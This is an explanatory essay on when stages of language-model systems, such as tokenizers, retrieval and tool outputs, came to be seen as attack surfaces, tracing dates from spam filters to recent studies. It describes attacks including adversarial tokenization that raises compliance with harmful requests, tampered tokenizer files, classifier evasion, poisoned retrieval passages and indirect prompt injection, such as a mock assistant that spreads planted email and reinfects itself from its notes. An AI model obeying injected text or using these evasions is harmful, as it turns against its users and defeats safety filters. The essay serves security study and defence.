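# Why the stages of a machine learning pipeline are recognized as attack surfaces only after deployment

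## What are the stages of a language-model system, and when does one count as a recognized attack surface?

A language-model system is software built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Other components split text into units the model can process, fetch documents, call outside services, store earlier computation for reuse and shorten histories that have grown too long. Any component that handles data on its way into, through or out of the model is a pipeline stage. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) traces security risks to the whole system, not only to the model.

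One reading of the field's short history is that engineers built these stages to save money or add features, companies put them into products, and only then did anyone ask what an attacker could do with them. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what "attack surface" means and which events are used to date deployment and recognition.

### The vocabulary

An attack surface is the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker "can try to enter, cause an effect on ..." the system, according to the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

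Michael Howard, a security manager at Microsoft, brought the phrase "attack surface" into software security in 2003. His group wanted to know how much more secure the next version of Windows was than the current one, but nobody could say how to measure it. In *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, Howard (2003) instead counted the features that could be attacked, whether or not they had flaws. He used past vulnerabilities to list 17 kinds of feature that attackers target, such as open network connections, services that run by default and guest accounts, and gave each a weight between 0.1 and 1.0. Windows 2000 scored 348.9, and a default installation of Windows Server 2003 scored 173.9, about half.

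*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) formalized the idea by describing a surface along three dimensions: the processes and data that an attacker wants or can use along the way, the channels that lead to them, and the access rights attached to them. More of any of these makes the surface larger. *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) became the most cited source for a definition. Their earlier version, from 2004, defined the surface as the actions that users can see from outside a system, together with the resources those actions affect. A team can list these actions and resources from a design. Howard's features came from past vulnerabilities, so a list of them would leave out a new kind of component until somebody had found a flaw in one.

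*Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 works that use the phrase "attack surface" and found that 459 of them (71%) neither define it nor cite a definition. The definitions that other works had cited gave the phrase six different meanings. Under one, the surface includes only points with a feasible attack. Under another, it consists of the vulnerabilities that users can reach, so a system without vulnerabilities has no attack surface. Anyone who uses either meaning cannot call a stage an attack surface until somebody has found an attack on it, which makes late recognition almost true by definition. NIST's definition avoids this problem because it requires only that an attacker "can try". A stage is then an attack surface from the first day that outside data reaches it, and when people recognized it as one can be investigated separately.

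A trust boundary is a place where data passes from a less trusted party or component to a more trusted one. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, says the two sides operate at different privilege levels, meaning they have different rights to read, change or run things. A stranger's email crosses a trust boundary when it enters a company's mail system. Other boundaries are harder to place, because competent engineers can disagree about what to trust.

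A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can reach and what they want. Threat modeling means working out from a system's design what could go wrong and what to do about it. Usage is often looser, and Shostack, who ran threat modeling at Microsoft, lists several other meanings and declines to choose among them.

Microsoft had a checklist of what could go wrong, called STRIDE after the initials of its six types of threat. In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) asked the company's product teams to go through these types during design, before looking for flaws in the code. In the magazine article *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues (2006) matched each threat to the security property that guards against it and to the parts of a system where it arises.

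| Threat | What happens | Property at stake | Where to look for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Someone passes for another user or system | Authentication | Processes, outside parties |
| Tampering | Someone changes data without permission | Integrity | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Repudiation | Someone acts and can plausibly deny it | Non-repudiation | Processes, outside parties |
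| Information disclosure | Someone sees data they should not see | Confidentiality | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Denial of service | The system becomes unavailable or unusable | Availability | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights they should not have | Authorization | Processes |

To use the table, a team draws a diagram of its system showing the programs, the stored data, the flows between them, and the people or systems outside. It marks the trust boundaries with dotted lines and then examines each element in turn. Microsoft adopted this method because brainstorming, even among experts, gave results that were neither complete nor repeatable. Shostack adds that the pairing of threats with elements is based on an unpublished analysis of known security flaws, and he does not claim that it suits every kind of software.

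The most general form of threat modeling drops the checklist. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, reduces it to asking what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it and whether it did a good job. He arrived at the phrasing between 2006 and 2014. He deliberately uses "we" in the questions, which means that each team looks at the part it is building, and finding threats that arise only from the combination of parts depends on teams talking to each other. He accepts this limitation because people can act on a smaller share of the findings when the view is wider.

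### One request through an email assistant

Suppose an office worker asks an assistant whether a supplier has confirmed a delivery date and, if so, to put it in the calendar.

A model computes on numbers, so the tokenizer first splits the sentence into numbered units called tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Researchers in machine translation popularized tokenizers that use pieces of words, so that a vocabulary of fixed size could cover rare words. Today the developer of a model usually supplies the tokenizer with it. All text goes through this stage, including the worker's question, the hidden instructions from the company that made the assistant and, a moment later, the supplier's emails. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list tokenizers under packaging and supply chain, where the attacker tampers with files that people download.

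Next the assistant searches the mailbox and adds to the model's input any messages that look relevant, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Researchers developed it so that a model could answer from documents it had not seen in training, and application developers use it to connect models to private or recent material. Anyone who has the worker's address can send messages to the mailbox, so an attacker at this stage needs no access to the model or the company's computers. According to Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, the attacker only needs to control content that the system may later retrieve, such as a web page, a PDF or an email. An attack in which the model acts on instructions hidden in such content is called indirect prompt injection.

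The emails contain a date, so the model produces a request to the calendar. An ordinary program carries out the request with the worker's permissions and adds the result to the model's input. Model companies and application developers built such tool calls so that models could look things up and act. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard released in November 2024, gives applications a common way to connect models to tools. This stage handles the worker's account data and any text the tool's provider returns. An attacker can gain more here than from a chatbot without tools, where a successful attack may yield only forbidden text. In a connected agent, the same attack can become a command to read, write or send data.

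One request of this kind may involve several calls to the model, each starting with the same long instructions. Before each call, the serving software checks a prefix cache, which stores computation for reuse when a new prompt begins the same way as an earlier one. Companies that run models built these caches to reduce response time and cost. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching in the API* (2024) announced a 50% discount on reused input. OpenAI's documentation now lists a discount of up to 95%, and caching is on by default for the models that support it. The cache holds computation derived from customers' prompts, on machines that may also serve other customers.

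If the conversation lasts all morning, it may exceed the model's length limit. Context compaction then replaces the older part with a summary, often written by a language model. Developers of agents added this step so that long tasks could continue past the limit. The summarized text mixes the worker's requests, the supplier's emails and output from the calendar, and nothing guarantees that the summary preserves who wrote what.

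Finally, the model answers that the supplier has confirmed and the date is in the calendar. Its developer trained it to follow instructions and be useful, and its answer can draw on text from every party involved so far.

Retrieval and tool calls bring in outsiders' text, so it is easy to mark a trust boundary next to them. The cache and the compaction step sit deep inside the operator's own system and work on data that has already come in. Hernan and colleagues discuss a similar case, a data flow wholly within a trust boundary. They write that a strict theorist would ignore it because everything there is trusted, while a practitioner would answer that anything can fail. They sympathize with both and would give the internal flow less effort than the exposed one. That is a sensible way to use limited time, but it puts a cache near the bottom of the list. This is a worry because, as they also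 write, threats often appear only when someone joins systems together, which breaks assumptions that each was built on. The email assistant is made almost entirely of joined systems. Even in 2026, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divide the subject into eight stages, none of them named for a cache or a compressor.

### Putting dates on recognition and deployment

Recognition is the point at which people publicly treat a stage as an attack surface. Five kinds of event can mark it.

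- A general warning: someone writes that this sort of component, or a class that plainly includes it, could be abused. No working attack is necessary.
- A public demonstration: someone shows an attack that works through the stage, on a product or a research system.
- A paper that names the stage as an attack surface in its own right and does not just mention it as a detail of some other attack.
- An entry in a shared taxonomy. The main ones are the LLM Top 10 from OWASP, a software-security nonprofit; ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI from the US research organization MITRE; and NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.
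- A vendor fix, or a number in the CVE list, the public register of known software vulnerabilities.

All five are public events, so they leave out what insiders knew. Kohnfelder and Garg's memo, for example, is dated April 1, 1999, but the public could not read it for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*. There is no good way to avoid this omission. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh had the same problem in *Windows of Vulnerability* (2000) when they dated the lives of individual software flaws. The moment of discovery is often unknowable because the discoverer may never tell anyone.

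Their scheme has seven states: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death. After disclosure, a flaw can be corrected, publicized or scripted in any order. "Scripting" means that someone automates the attack so that unskilled people can use it. One of their cases was a flaw in a phone-book script that came with two web servers. The flaw became public on February 5, 1996, advisories with corrections followed within weeks, and an attack script appeared in June. Break-ins did not rise much until August and continued until November 1998. The dates for this one bug span more than two and a half years, and the dates for a whole class of component are unlikely to be closer together.

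Three markers are enough to date deployment. First release is the day when people outside the developer's organization can first get the component. Wide use means that several products with many users run on it. Default use means that it is on unless somebody turns it off. Howard gave a reason to separate wide use from default use. Attackers prefer popular targets, but they will attack a default feature even if few people care about it, because so many machines run it. First release and default use can fall on the same day, as they did for OpenAI's prompt caching, which was automatic from launch. Wide use is the hardest marker to date because it rarely begins on a specific day, but it matters most because the lag is the time between a stage's wide use and its recognition.

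*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) measured this kind of gap for 700 releases of 38 popular software packages, counting the time from release to the first publicly reported vulnerability that attackers could exploit. The median was 110 days, and the range ran from one day to over three years. The paper uses the term "negative honeymoon" for cases where the first vulnerability came sooner after release than the second came after the first, but the wait itself was never negative. Arbaugh and his colleagues likewise count a flaw as existing only once the software could be in use. For a type of component, however, the lag can be negative, because people can warn about it or attack a prototype years before any large product contains it.

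An invented example shows how much the choice of markers matters. In it, a stage translates incoming mail before the model reads it. A laboratory releases the stage in March 2019, it reaches wide use in June 2022, and it becomes the default in January 2024. The cells give the lag in months, and a minus sign means that recognition came first.

| Marker of recognition | From first release | From wide use | From default use |
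| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General warning, October 2020 | 19 | −20 | −39 |
| Public demonstration, April 2021 | 25 | −14 | −33 |
| Paper naming the stage, November 2022 | 44 | 5 | −14 |
| Taxonomy entry, July 2024 | 64 | 25 | 6 |
| Vendor fix, February 2025 | 71 | 32 | 13 |

So one history gives fifteen lags, from nearly six years late to more than three years early, depending on which pair of markers is used. A critic of the industry could accurately cite the 64 months between release and the taxonomy entry, while a defender could just as accurately point out that the demonstration came 14 months before wide use. A comparison between stages therefore means little unless it uses the same pair of markers for each. Taxonomy entries also tend to come late because compilers usually wait until there is a literature to classify, so a late entry is weak evidence that nobody had noticed the problem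 earlier. A missing demonstration is better evidence, though it may only mean that nobody published one.

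## When did tokenizers come to be seen as something to attack?

For years engineers treated tokenization as a routine step and assumed that the numbers it produced faithfully represented the input text. Researchers have since found several ways this assumption fails, most of them between 2021 and 2026, and more than one group believed it was the first to examine the problem.

### How a word becomes tokens

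Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) describes the steps. A program starts with a vocabulary of single characters and a large body of text. It finds the two neighboring tokens that occur together most often, joins them into a new token and records the join as a rule. Since "i" and "n" often appear together in English, "in" is likely to become a token early, and later rounds may join it to its neighbors. The program repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose, such as the roughly 128,000 tokens of Meta's Llama 3.

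To split new text, the tokenizer starts from single characters and applies the rules in their original order until none fits. Llama 3's rules split "penguin" into "p" and "enguin". The result is the same every time, and Geh and colleagues call it the canonical tokenization. But the vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", which spell the same word. A seven-letter word has six gaps between letters, and each gap can be cut or not, so the word can be split in 2^6 = 64 ways. Only splits whose pieces are all in the vocabulary are valid, but their number still grows exponentially with the length of the text. The model is trained only on canonical tokenizations. Any other split is a different sequence of numbers, and nothing in the design guarantees that the model will respond to it in the same way.

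Two other common methods are WordPiece and Unigram. WordPiece also builds tokens by merging pairs, but it picks them by how strongly the two pieces go together rather than by raw frequency. Unigram starts with a large vocabulary and removes the pieces that matter least. *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-3 and Llama 2 as BPE models, BERT as a WordPiece model and ALBERT as a Unigram model.

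Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch brought BPE to machine translation in a paper posted in 2015 and published in 2016. OpenAI's GPT-2 used BPE in 2019, by which time Google had released BERT, which uses WordPiece. That makes 2019 a fair date for wide use of these tokenizers, though an earlier date is arguable if translation services count. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, June 2021) described both BPE and WordPiece as common in deployed systems.

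### Spam filters came first

Tokenizers that split text into whole words are much older, and spam filters depended on them. In 2004, Wittel and Wu's *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* sorted spammers' tricks into four main classes and listed "Tokenization" first. This class covered any change to a message that stopped the filter from picking out the telling words. Wittel and Wu were not very worried about it, because such changes leave odd fragments that rarely occur in legitimate mail, and a filter can learn to treat those fragments as signs of spam. Their experiment tested a different attack, adding ordinary words, which fooled one of two filters. On tokenizers, the paper therefore offers a general warning and a record of what spammers were already doing.

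The idea stayed in the spam-filtering literature. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) connects tokenization attacks with a filter's preprocessing stage, which comes close to naming the stage as a target. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reports an earlier test in which these attacks had limited effect on traditional filters, while adding or substituting words did serious damage. People who built filters therefore knew about the weakness and had some reason to give it low priority.

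The low ranking made less sense once companies used text classifiers for more than mail. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt seven hate-speech detectors from earlier papers and found that simple edits, including changes to word boundaries, let hateful text evade all of them to some degree. They also showed publicly that a combination of edits worked against a commercial product, Google's toxicity scorer Perspective, although the tokenizer was only one of several causes. Detectors that read text character by character held up better than those that relied on whole words, as one would expect if word splitting was part of the problem.

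### Text that looks the same and is not

Two of the 2018 authors then turned to the stages before the model. In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) wrote that research on attacks had concentrated on models and given little attention to the "indexing stage", where software converts text into numbers. In April 2021 they reported that characters with no visible width could change the results of 11 out of 12 commercial text services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, eight of them strongly. They informed the companies and proposed a simple check on incoming text. The paper meets two markers, since it demonstrates an attack on products and names a stage other than the model as the target. However, the indexing stage is not quite the tokenizer, because their description of the pipeline places splitting text into words in preprocessing, one step earlier.

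Two months later Boucher and colleagues published a broader study of the same weakness. They tested invisible characters, letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, and control characters that reorder or delete text on the screen. They attacked five open-source models and three commercial ones, from Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, on tasks ranging from translation to detecting toxic comments. Every model was vulnerable, and three such changes made most of them useless. In a test on Google's search engine, a common query returned about 990 million results, but the same query padded with invisible characters returned none until the researchers reported the problem to the company.

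The tokenizer matters here because it works on the encoded characters and not on what appears on the screen. An unfamiliar character inside a word can make it break the word into short pieces or replace part of it with a marker for unknown text. Engineers had assumed that a person and a model given the same sentence were reading the same thing, and Boucher and colleagues showed that they may not be. They called the result a "surprisingly large attack surface" and found it odd that developers had been so careless, given how long attackers had been exploiting unchecked input in other software. (A general list of machine-learning risks from 2020 had already mentioned text encoding.)

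Boucher and colleagues mostly attribute their 2021 attack to the gap between how text is displayed and how it is encoded, and they expected trouble whichever tokenizer a system used. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on automated fact-checking, describes the same attack as one that "mainly breaks the tokenization step". Both readings are reasonable, but in 2021 no paper had yet focused on the tokenizer as a target.

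Publicizing the weakness has not fixed it. The vulnerability scanner garak now includes a test based on *Bad Characters*, so anyone can check a language model for the problem with a standard tool. Yet *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (September 2026) found that invisible and lookalike characters still mislead detectors of spam text messages. The characters also passed through real phone networks intact and displayed normally on Android and iOS.

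### The vocabulary and the file

In February 2023, two independent pieces of work examined the tokenizer itself. One, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), described tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave strangely. A GPT model reliably insulted Watkins when asked about one of them. The follow-up post *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traced some of these "glitch tokens" to an online shop's code and to Reddit usernames. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that, in general, such tokens arise because developers build the tokenizer separately from the model, so a string can enter the vocabulary but appear rarely or never in the model's training text. The model then has a number for the string but has learned almost nothing about it.

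LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* page dates the first post to February 5, and by February 14 Rumbelow and Watkins had added that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT. In June, Willison (2023) shared examples of a later model, GPT-4, still garbling a Reddit username that had its own token. The posts describe a malfunction and mention no attacker, so the vendor fix is the marker they meet most clearly.

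*Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who takes an open model, alters its tokenizer file and publishes the result for others to download. The model's parameters are unchanged, so inspecting them would not reveal the attack. On nine language models and three tasks (judging sentiment, finding names and translating), the altered tokenizer changed the output for chosen words and was designed to leave other text alone. The attack worked with BPE, WordPiece and Unigram tokenizers. It relies on users assuming that the tokenizer they download is the one the developer made.

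Huang and colleagues say they are the first to study the risks of open models "through the lens of the tokenizer". Among papers on the subword tokenizers of modern language models, theirs most clearly identifies the tokenizer as an attack surface, because the whole attack consists of changing it. The attack is also a supply-chain risk, the category in which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang still place tokenizers in 2026. A team that thought of tokenizers only in that category would check where its files came from but might never ask what happens to text when it is tokenized.

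### Splits that mislead, and splits nobody trained on

Even a tokenizer that no one has tampered with can split ordinary text in the wrong place. In May 2024, Wang and colleagues first posted a test set of sentences that tokenizers tend to split into words the writer did not intend, each followed by a question that depends on the right reading. Such sentences are more common in Chinese because it has no spaces between words. For the English ones, the researchers had to leave some spaces out. GPT-4o incorrectly answered 61% of the 44 handwritten Chinese questions and 64% of the 14 English ones.

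These figures do not measure how often bad splits cause errors in normal use, because the researchers chose the sentences to cause trouble and 14 questions are very few. A comparison on 231 automatically generated Chinese items is more informative. Qwen-7B got 80% of them wrong, and the much larger Qwen1.5-72B got 40% wrong. The two models share a vocabulary, and where only the larger one succeeded, both had started from the same faulty split, so a stronger model can often overcome a bad split. The study demonstrates, on commercial products, that input can degrade a model through its tokenizer. Wang and colleagues also claim to be first, and name only Land and Bartolo as having previously discussed the shortcomings of language models' tokenizers.

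In March 2025, Geh and colleagues kept the text the same and changed only how it was split into tokens. They gave 15 multiple-choice questions to small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, sampling 128 alternative splits at each distance from the canonical one. Accuracy fell gradually as the splits became more unusual, so the models could still interpret much of the text in forms absent from their training. Unusual splits also made all three models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Developers had in effect assumed that safety training on a sentence's canonical split would cover its other splits too.

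A company that hosts a model normally accepts text and runs the tokenizer itself, so an outsider cannot choose how the text is split into tokens. The concern is therefore greatest for models that people run on their own machines and for any interface that accepts token numbers directly.

### Was the 2025 attack new?

Geh and colleagues call tokenization a "previously neglected axis of attack" and write that, as far as they know, nobody had explored adversarial tokenization as an attack before. The claim is wrong if "tokenization" means the stage in general, because Wittel and Wu described a class of attack called tokenization 21 years earlier. In April 2025, a month after Geh and colleagues' paper, *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* listed tokenization among the standard attacks on spam filters.

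The narrower claim is consistent with the earlier work described here. Spammers changed the visible text, Boucher and colleagues changed the characters behind it, Huang and colleagues changed the tokenizer's file, and Wang and colleagues chose misleading sentences. In each case, the tokenizer in use still split the text in its one standard way. Geh and colleagues kept the text and the tokenizer but used a different valid split. Researchers had already published work on alternative splits, though. Taku Kudo proposed in 2018 training translation models on several splits of the same text to make them more robust, and Geh and colleagues cite work that re-splits text as a defense.

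Five groups of researchers claimed priority within four years. Pajola and Conti said they were the first to study zero-width characters in attacks on machine learning. Two months later, Boucher and colleagues said theirs was the first imperceptible class of attack on modern language systems. Huang, Wang and Geh, each with colleagues, also made claims of priority. Most of these claims are defensible when read narrowly, but using the latest to date the recognition of tokenizers as an attack surface would put it in 2025, which is far too late.

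### The tools, and the way out

Later in 2025, more specific evidence of the tokenizer's role came from *The TokenBreak Attack*, an announcement by Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) for the security company HiddenLayer. They reported that small changes to a text could get it past some classifiers that screen for prompt injection, toxicity or spam. Classifiers with BPE or WordPiece tokenizers were vulnerable and those with Unigram tokenizers were not, so they concluded that "the root cause lies in the tokenizer". The accompanying paper, *TokenBreak* (2025), is about classifiers that protect another system, often a language model. Such a classifier is useful only if it interprets text much as that system does. The announcement meets the demonstration marker and, because it identifies the tokenizer as the root cause, the naming marker.

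Researchers who specialize in attacking models also trusted the tokenizer. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, checked how existing research tools handled it. Many of these tools search for token sequences that defeat a model, then check that a person could produce them by typing. They ran that check on separate fragments of the input, but a real tokenizer processes the whole conversation together and may merge characters across the boundaries between fragments. Some sequences recorded as successful could therefore never have occurred. A stricter check found extra impossible sequences in 94% of 3,000 runs, although these made up only 2% of all candidates. Together with other corrections to tokenization, it raised the measured success of attacks by as much as 28% on some models, so earlier tests may have made those models look safer than they were. Because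 this was a measurement error rather than an attack on a tokenizer, it does not count as a marker of recognition. It does show that even specialists trusted this stage for a long time, since the toolbox's developers described the faults in November 2025 as "previously unrecognized problems".

Unlike the results above, which all concern input text, *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, September 2026) examined output text. A model produces numbers, and the tokenizer looks up each one in a table to turn it back into readable text. Different entries sit in different places in memory, so the lookups leave faint traces in the processor's cache (not the prompt caches of model companies), and another program on the same computer can detect these traces. A leak like this, through how a system behaves rather than through its output, is called a side channel.

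Weiss and colleagues tested two widely used software packages for running models locally, Llama.cpp and Hugging Face's library, with Phi-3-mini and Llama 3, on a laptop and a desktop. Direct guesses of a token from a single trace were right less than 1% of the time. But the traces arrive in the order of the words, and a second language model could use that order to fill in the gaps. An AI judge rated between 56% and 87% of the reconstructed general conversations as equivalent in meaning to the originals, and between 78% and 93% of the medical ones. The attacker needs a program that already runs on the victim's machine, shares a processor core with the model and has studied the same running server beforehand. These requirements make the attack harder, but many people run models locally precisely to keep their text private. The paper demonstrates that the decoding half of the tokenizer can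 be a target, about seven years after such tokenizers came into wide use.

### How late was recognition?

The date depends on whether a subword tokenizer counts as a new stage or as a new version of an old one. The table shows the earliest clear event for each reading and its lag from 2019.

| Marker | Word tokenizers | Subword tokenizers | Lag for subword tokenizers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General warning | 2004, Wittel and Wu | 2020, the general risk list | About 1 year |
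| Public demonstration | 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues | June 2021, Boucher and colleagues | About 2 years |
| Paper naming the stage | 2004, Wittel and Wu | February 2023, Huang and colleagues | About 4 years |
| Vendor fix | No single date | February 2023, ChatGPT | About 4 years |

The subword column lists the June 2021 demonstration rather than the April one because all five of Boucher and colleagues' open models are known to use BPE or WordPiece, while the tokenizers in the commercial services that Pajola and Conti tested are not public. On the older reading, warnings and a demonstration both came before 2019, so the lag is negative. On the newer reading, it is one to four years. The newer reading better reflects the problems that language model developers faced, because subword vocabularies brought some, such as glitch tokens, that a 2004 spam filter did not have. But the basic warning,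 that an attacker can target the step that splits text, was already in the spam literature by 2019. Boucher and colleagues found that engineers who built spam filters had known about invisible characters but had not treated them as a primary concern.

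## When did retrieved documents and tool outputs come to be seen as ways in?

An attack through a retrieved document or a tool's output can consist of ordinary sentences, whereas most attacks on tokenizers need odd material, such as invisible characters or unusual splits. In the email assistant, the worker's question, the supplier's message and the calendar's output all end up in one input. If the supplier's message includes a request addressed to the assistant, the model may carry it out as though the worker had made it.

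Developers try to keep the parts separate by putting labels around them and training the model to prioritize instructions from the company and the user. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence, and nothing outside the model enforces them. GPT-4, for example, had a separate field for the developer's instructions, but in *Prompt injection*, Simon Willison (2023) overrode them with a user message. Willison, a programmer, had named this kind of attack seven months earlier.

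Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the site's database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that this fix won't work for language models, because a model predicts the next token from all the text so far without distinguishing data from instructions. David C thinks developers can make prompt injection rarer and less damaging but may never be able to rule it out.

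### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy recounts an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Engineers there had given the compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run, permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics in a file there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

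The compiler "serves two masters", the user and the company, and it had no way to state whose authority it was using for a given action. Hardy did not blame the code that wrote the output, which was correct when written and became wrong when the engineers added the new permission. To notice this, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Hardy's solution was the capability, an object that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user who wants output in a particular file then has to give the compiler their own right to write there.

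The email assistant is a deputy in the same position, because it acts with the worker's permissions on text that other people wrote. David C borrows Hardy's term and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Hardy's compiler received the user's file name as a separate item, so a programmer could attach the right authority to it. That isn't possible with a language model, which receives everything as one run of text.

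### Search spam

People planted text for retrieval systems to find long before language models read the results. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, in *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005), define spamming as any deliberate action meant to rank a web page higher than its true value deserves. They describe the simplest technique, adding words to the body of a page, as almost as old as search engines.

It worked because of how the engines scored relevance. For each word in the query, a common formula multiplied the word's share of the page by its rarity across the whole collection. In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's example, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, which gives 0.2, and appears in 4 of the collection's 40 documents, which gives 10. The word adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the page's score. A spammer has little control over how rare a word is on the web, but can repeat it on their own page. If "apple" made up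 12 of the 30 words, it would add 4.

Search companies already knew that people would manipulate public text to influence retrieval. Spammers had abused the keyword field in a page's header so heavily that by 2005 search engines gave it little weight or ignored it. In May of that year, researchers met in Chiba, Japan, for the *First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (AIRWeb, 2005). Ask Jeeves sponsored it, and the program committee included people from Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and IBM. The eight papers covered subjects such as link spam, blog spam and the reverse engineering of ranking algorithms. The series reached its fifth workshop in April 2009, according to AIRWeb's *Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web*. People had therefore warned of attacks on retrieval from public text, demonstrated them and formed a research field to study them well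 before anyone connected a language model to retrieval.

Web spammers in 2005 wanted people's attention. A page that ranked too high could waste a reader's time or be used to cheat them, but the search engine did not follow instructions written on the page. That changed when companies put language models on top of search. In early 2023, the AI researcher Mark Riedl added a line to his academic profile, in white text on a white background, asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. Willison reported that Bing did so. Spammers had long hidden text from human visitors, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina gave hiding techniques their own category, but Riedl's text was new in that it gave the search engine an instruction.

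### Poisoned passages

Patrick Lewis and colleagues, many of them at Facebook, named retrieval-augmented generation in 2020, in work that used Wikipedia as the source of passages. Most later systems of this kind rank passages by meaning rather than word counts. An embedding model turns each passage and each question into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A common score for a passage p and a question q is the dot product, Emb(p) · Emb(q), which multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. For the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1), the score is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. The system adds the highest-scoring passages to the model's input. The score does not depend on who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

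In October 2023, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues tested whether a handful of planted passages could be retrieved for a very wide range of questions. They reported that 50 computer-generated passages, built for one set of questions, misled retrieval for more than 94% of questions in other collections, on finance and from online forums. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, point out that the test assumed the attacker controlled the tokens, while an outsider who can only post a web page controls just the text.

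PoisonedRAG, by Wei Zou and colleagues (February 2024), measured the attack's effect on the model's answer. For each target question, they added five texts to a collection of millions, and the model gave the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. Later surveys repeat the figure, including *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025). It assumes an attacker who knows the exact question in advance. Ben-Tov and Sharif consider that assumption too simple, since people word the same question in many ways. They also note that such attacks got their passages retrieved by repeating the target question inside them.

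Ben-Tov and Sharif's December 2024 study is the most thorough of the three on the retrieval step. They tested nine popular embedding models and varied how much the attacker knew.

| What the attacker knows | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The exact question | The planted passage consistently ranked first |
| Only the topic, such as a public figure | Planted passages reached the top results for most questions while making up 0.0001% of the collection or less |
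| Almost nothing about the questions | Still possible, but the attacker needed relatively many passages |

The middle row is the closest to real search spam, and 0.0001% is one passage in a million. The attacker in these tests could inspect the embedding model but could not read the collection. Such access to the model was plausible, because seven of the ten best-performing retrievers at the time were open source.

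Their comparison also suggests that earlier success rates are a poor guide to other retrievers, because previous studies had often used Contriever, which turned out to be abnormally easy to attack. Models that rank by dot product were more vulnerable than models that use cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two vectors and ignores their length. The example above suggests why. If the passage's vector were (4, 2) instead of (2, 1), its direction and cosine similarity would stay the same, but its dot product with the question would double to 8.

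The first of these studies appeared more than three years after the 2020 paper, but less than a year after retrieval reached products with very large numbers of users in 2023. If search spam counts as an earlier form of the same attack, the warning came 15 years early. Ben-Tov and Sharif accept this broader reading and describe their attack as search-engine optimization throughout. Early developers of retrieval-augmented systems almost certainly knew about search spam, but they may have worried less about it because they searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia and not the live web.

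### The warning and the launch

Prompt injection attacks give the model instructions. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) credits the company Preamble with discovering this kind of attack in May 2022 and reporting it privately to OpenAI. The public learned of it that September, when Willison published the name. At that point the attacker was usually the person typing, and the usual result was that this person saw a silly answer. Willison later wrote that this is not a crisis for an application that shows its output only to the person who sent the text.

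In *More than you've asked for* (February 2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues coined the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks by someone who never interacts directly with the application. In the revised version, *Not what you've signed up for* (May 2023), they wrote that people had until then assumed that the user was the one prompting the model.

They tested the idea first on a mock assistant that could search, open web addresses, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes. Every tool returned prepared content, so the assistant could not reach any real system. Planted text took control of the assistant in each of the ways they had set out to show. In one demonstration, an infected email client sent the planted message to the people in its user's address book. In another, the assistant saved part of the attack in its notes and was infected again when it read them after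 a complete reset.

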